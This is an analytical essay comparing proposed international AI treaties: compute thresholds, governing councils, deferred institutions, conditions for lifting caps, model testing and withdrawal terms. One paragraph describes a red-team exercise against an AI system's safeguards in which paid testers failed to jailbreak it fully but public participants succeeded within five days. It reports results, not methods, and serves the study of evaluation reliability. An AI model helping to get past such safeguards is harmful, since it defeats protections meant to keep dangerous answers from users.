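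If Anyone Builds It backs up its compute limit with a rule on chips. States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored data centres. Sixteen of these chips can do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need two years of continuous running to reach the limit of 10^24, so a group with an unmonitored cluster would find it hard to train a banned model from scratch. But the draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model, which the same chips would pass in about ten weeks. They would pass 10^22, where the duty to report begins, in a week.

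### Six votes out of fifteen

If Anyone Builds It proposes an agency with the same three organs as the chemical weapons body: a conference of all the parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would spend up to 24 hours seeking consensus and then vote.

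The body that could change the limit would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting decides. Six votes could therefore change the limit for every country in the treaty, even if the United States and China both voted against the change.

Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the secretariat and a council majority could also change specific definitions and methods of enforcement. Changing an article's purpose or the voting rules would require an amendment, which any one state could block, so the council could not openly give itself new powers. But it could lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 operations to 10^20 without changing any article's purpose, because the draft sets no floor. If a state complained, the dispute procedure would return the matter to the same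 council. Members of the chemical weapons ban are better protected, because a single objection to a change in the schedules sends the matter to the full conference.

The objection from consent is strongest on research. The draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient, partly because such research makes a compute limit less effective. A division of the secretariat would classify this research as "controlled" or "banned", and could propose new definitions of both. It might also interview researchers who used to work in these fields and track where they work now. The Director-General could make a scientist's current project illegal under a treaty that the scientist's parliament had ratified when the project was lawful.

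The drafters accept all this for the sake of speed. A compute limit that took as long to change as the Novichok listing did would be far out of date by the time it changed, whereas this council could keep up. A government that thought superintelligence would kill everyone might well accept these terms, but one that thought the danger remote would be giving six foreign governments control of an industry for little benefit.

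### Putting the hard part off

Miotti's draft leaves much more for later. Its parties would commit to "good-faith negotiations" on an agency, which would then enforce the treaty and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely. Until then, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but the draft, like the climate convention, has no stated procedure for deciding on changes.

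Promises to negotiate in good faith have a poor record. The NPT contains one on nuclear disarmament, and 56 years after the treaty took effect, all five of its nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. The draft would also take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it. That would let the United States and China bring it into force quickly, but it would also let two countries with no AI companies do so.

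Cass-Beggs and colleagues put off more again, and do so deliberately. They suggest leaving all bodies except the conference to later protocols so that states can sign the convention quickly. They would negotiate a protocol on safety first, perhaps among a core group of countries. It would have four tiers:

- AI with negligible risk needs no international rules.
- Developers of AI with manageable risk need a licence that meets common standards.
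- Only a joint international laboratory may build and run AI whose risk is higher but still tolerable.
- Nobody may build AI with unacceptable risk until better safety measures exist.

They hope to separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how risky a particular model is. They cite the example of nuclear regulators, who typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that figure from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for frontier models. Two governments could agree on one in 10,000 and still disagree about the same model, with one putting it in the second tier and the other in the fourth.

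Belfield would build institutions gradually instead of negotiating a grand treaty. The safety institutes would test models, their network would become an International AI Agency, and the agency would try out inspections. Belfield describes a 10^26 threshold that would rise over time to cover only the largest models, while Miotti expects thresholds to fall. An agency left to set the threshold without instructions would have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

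### Who gains if the parties can't agree?

Finke would have the cap apply from the start and leave only the conditions for loosening it to be decided later. The ozone treaties put off setting limits at first, but Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that.

A government that gives up a profitable activity will want to know when it can start again, and past treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some have time limits, and most set out how a single state can leave.

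Finke considers several kinds of condition for ending the cap and finds a weakness in each. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge safety, but governments might not accept its judgement. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Finke therefore recommends that a new organisation spend five years working out conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree to these conditions. If they did not, they could either agree to extend the cap by two years or let it end.

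That last step is the weakness, because the cap ends unless the parties agree on something. A country that expects to win a race can reject every proposal and wait for the fifth year. Finke also warns that developers who expect the cap to lapse will spend the time preparing. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the default favoured the cuts.

States could reverse Finke's default and keep the cap until they agree on conditions. That would give the countries with the leading developers a reason to negotiate, but also a reason not to sign. Finke wants the parties to keep control because some will fear AI more than others, and neither group would trust an organisation to set the conditions alone. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of parties could instead be enough, but the parties would then argue about who is in the subset.

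### A dangerous model below the limit

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, half the threshold for a ban in the first two drafts, and puts it on sale in March. In July, outside researchers discover that the model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a power grid.

Under If Anyone Builds It, the company had to report the run before starting it, hand over its code and wait up to 30 days for an answer, or longer if the agency wanted more time. The agency could have examined the half-trained model and ordered a pause, and its staff might have noticed the problem before March if they had thought to test for it. In July the Director-General could lower the limit to 3 × 10^23 the same day, and the council would have 30 days to confirm the change. The agency's express powers are over training, though, and the draft doesn't clearly let it withdraw a finished model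 that broke no rule. Similar models would become illegal while this one stayed on sale, unless its home government stepped in.

Miotti's draft has the weakest institutions of the three but the widest ban, which covers "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems" of any size. It also requires tested emergency plans, which could include cutting off access to a model. The home government could take this model off the market within hours. But it would also decide whether the model was "highly dangerous", and it might not want to be hard on a successful company. Other governments could use the treaty's hotline or report the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, each have a veto. A decision on the threshold would have to wait for the next meeting in Geneva, which would be eleven months away if the parties had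 just met in June.

Under the conditional treaty, the outcome depends on where the institutes had set their threshold. At 10^23 operations, they would have tested the model repeatedly during development. At 10^24, the duty to test would not have applied, and the institutes would have learned about the problem in July, at the same time as the public. They could then lower the threshold or add a measure other than compute, but Scholefield and colleagues don't specify how institutes from different countries would decide. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the parties would have to pause the model's "development", a term that fits poorly with a product already on sale.

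| | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice | Agency staff before release; outsiders after | Home regulator, developer or whistleblower | Institutes, if the model is above their threshold; otherwise outsiders |
| Who decides | Director-General, then council | Home government | Institutes, then home government |
| Time to act on this model | No clear power | Hours, if the home government is willing | No deadline |
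| Time to change the limit | Same day, confirmed within 30 days | Up to a year, with no voting rule | No deadline |

If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), none of the three would help much, because thousands of people would already have the model.

The reporting duty in If Anyone Builds It would also weaken over time. If computing needs fell ninefold each year, a developer could match this model in under two years with fewer than 10^22 operations, and would not have to tell the agency. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and the agency could also lower the limits, but it would have to do so before it had seen such a model.

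### Tests that developers can influence

A safety institute that can halt a model worth billions of dollars will come under pressure, and it needs the developer's help. Scholefield and colleagues note that some developers claim to get better results from their own models than outsiders can, because they know them best. Developers also have a reason not to find problems. The conditional treaty therefore calls for public bodies to test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings, at intervals the institutes approve.

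Countries would still have to decide whose institute does the testing. Tests of this depth may require security clearance, and an institute might be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other countries would then have to accept the results. China, for example, would have to rely on an American institute's assessment of American models, and vice versa.

The draft's wording also leaves a gap for models the institutes are unsure about. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises only if they determine that it poses one. They will often be unsure. Britain's institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe.

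Finke cites evidence that test results can depend heavily on who does the testing. The developers of one AI system's safeguards paid people to try to get harmful answers from the system. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten set tasks, though many succeeded on some. The developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A treaty body that relied on the first result would have been too confident in the safeguards.

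Researchers have suggested two remedies. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would first identify what evidence would persuade a government to act, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help, and then design practical tests from there. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe. They concede that developers can't yet explain how their models reach conclusions, so in practice regulators would fall back on broader assessments of risk. Even then, a model would have to wait if testers were unsure whether it was safe.

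In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) want verifiable, independently auditable constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. A rule about process, such as a duty to secure a model's weights before training ends, should go out of date more slowly than a compute limit or a test score. But an auditor needs a standard for what counts as secure, and someone has to keep that standard up to date too.

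### States that leave or never join

Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke reasons that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Only 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods that short or shorter.

If a leading country left, the other members would have only the same four months' warning. A cap on training does not remove a country's chips. The largest known AI data centre could do 10^26 operations in about two days, so a country with one that size could start training when its notice expired and have a frontier-scale model within a week.

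*If Anyone Builds It* deals with this problem severely. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and during that time hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still face "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on its data centres, though except in emergencies the members would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions. The parties would agree not to treat such strikes as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this, and the UN's 1974 list of aggressive acts includes bombing another state. It is hard to imagine the US Senate ratifying a treaty with these terms for leaving, or Beijing accepting them.

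The draft's council could order an inspection of any suspected site in a member state, with access within 24 hours. However, the inspected state must approve the inspectors, and the agency would keep lists of approved names. A government with something to hide could weaken this power by being very slow to approve inspectors.

Writers disagree about whether the great powers would want to stay in a treaty. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the power that AI could give a state, which is why both countries invest so much in it. If Martin and Kelly are right, a state that can see the other holding back has little reason to leave, so the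 terms for leaving matter less than the means of checking. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies the same idea, proposing a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not need trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Chinese and Western researchers, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other.

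Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal. A cap that let each country keep its existing models could lock China into second place, because the American models are better. A cap like Miotti's, which would ban the use of large models, would hurt the United States more.

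Trade restrictions could also keep countries in a treaty once it existed. Belfield would let only countries that met the agency's standards import the most advanced chips, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from countries outside it. The threat of losing those imports would work on countries that buy their chips abroad, such as China, which has been short of advanced ones. It would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them.
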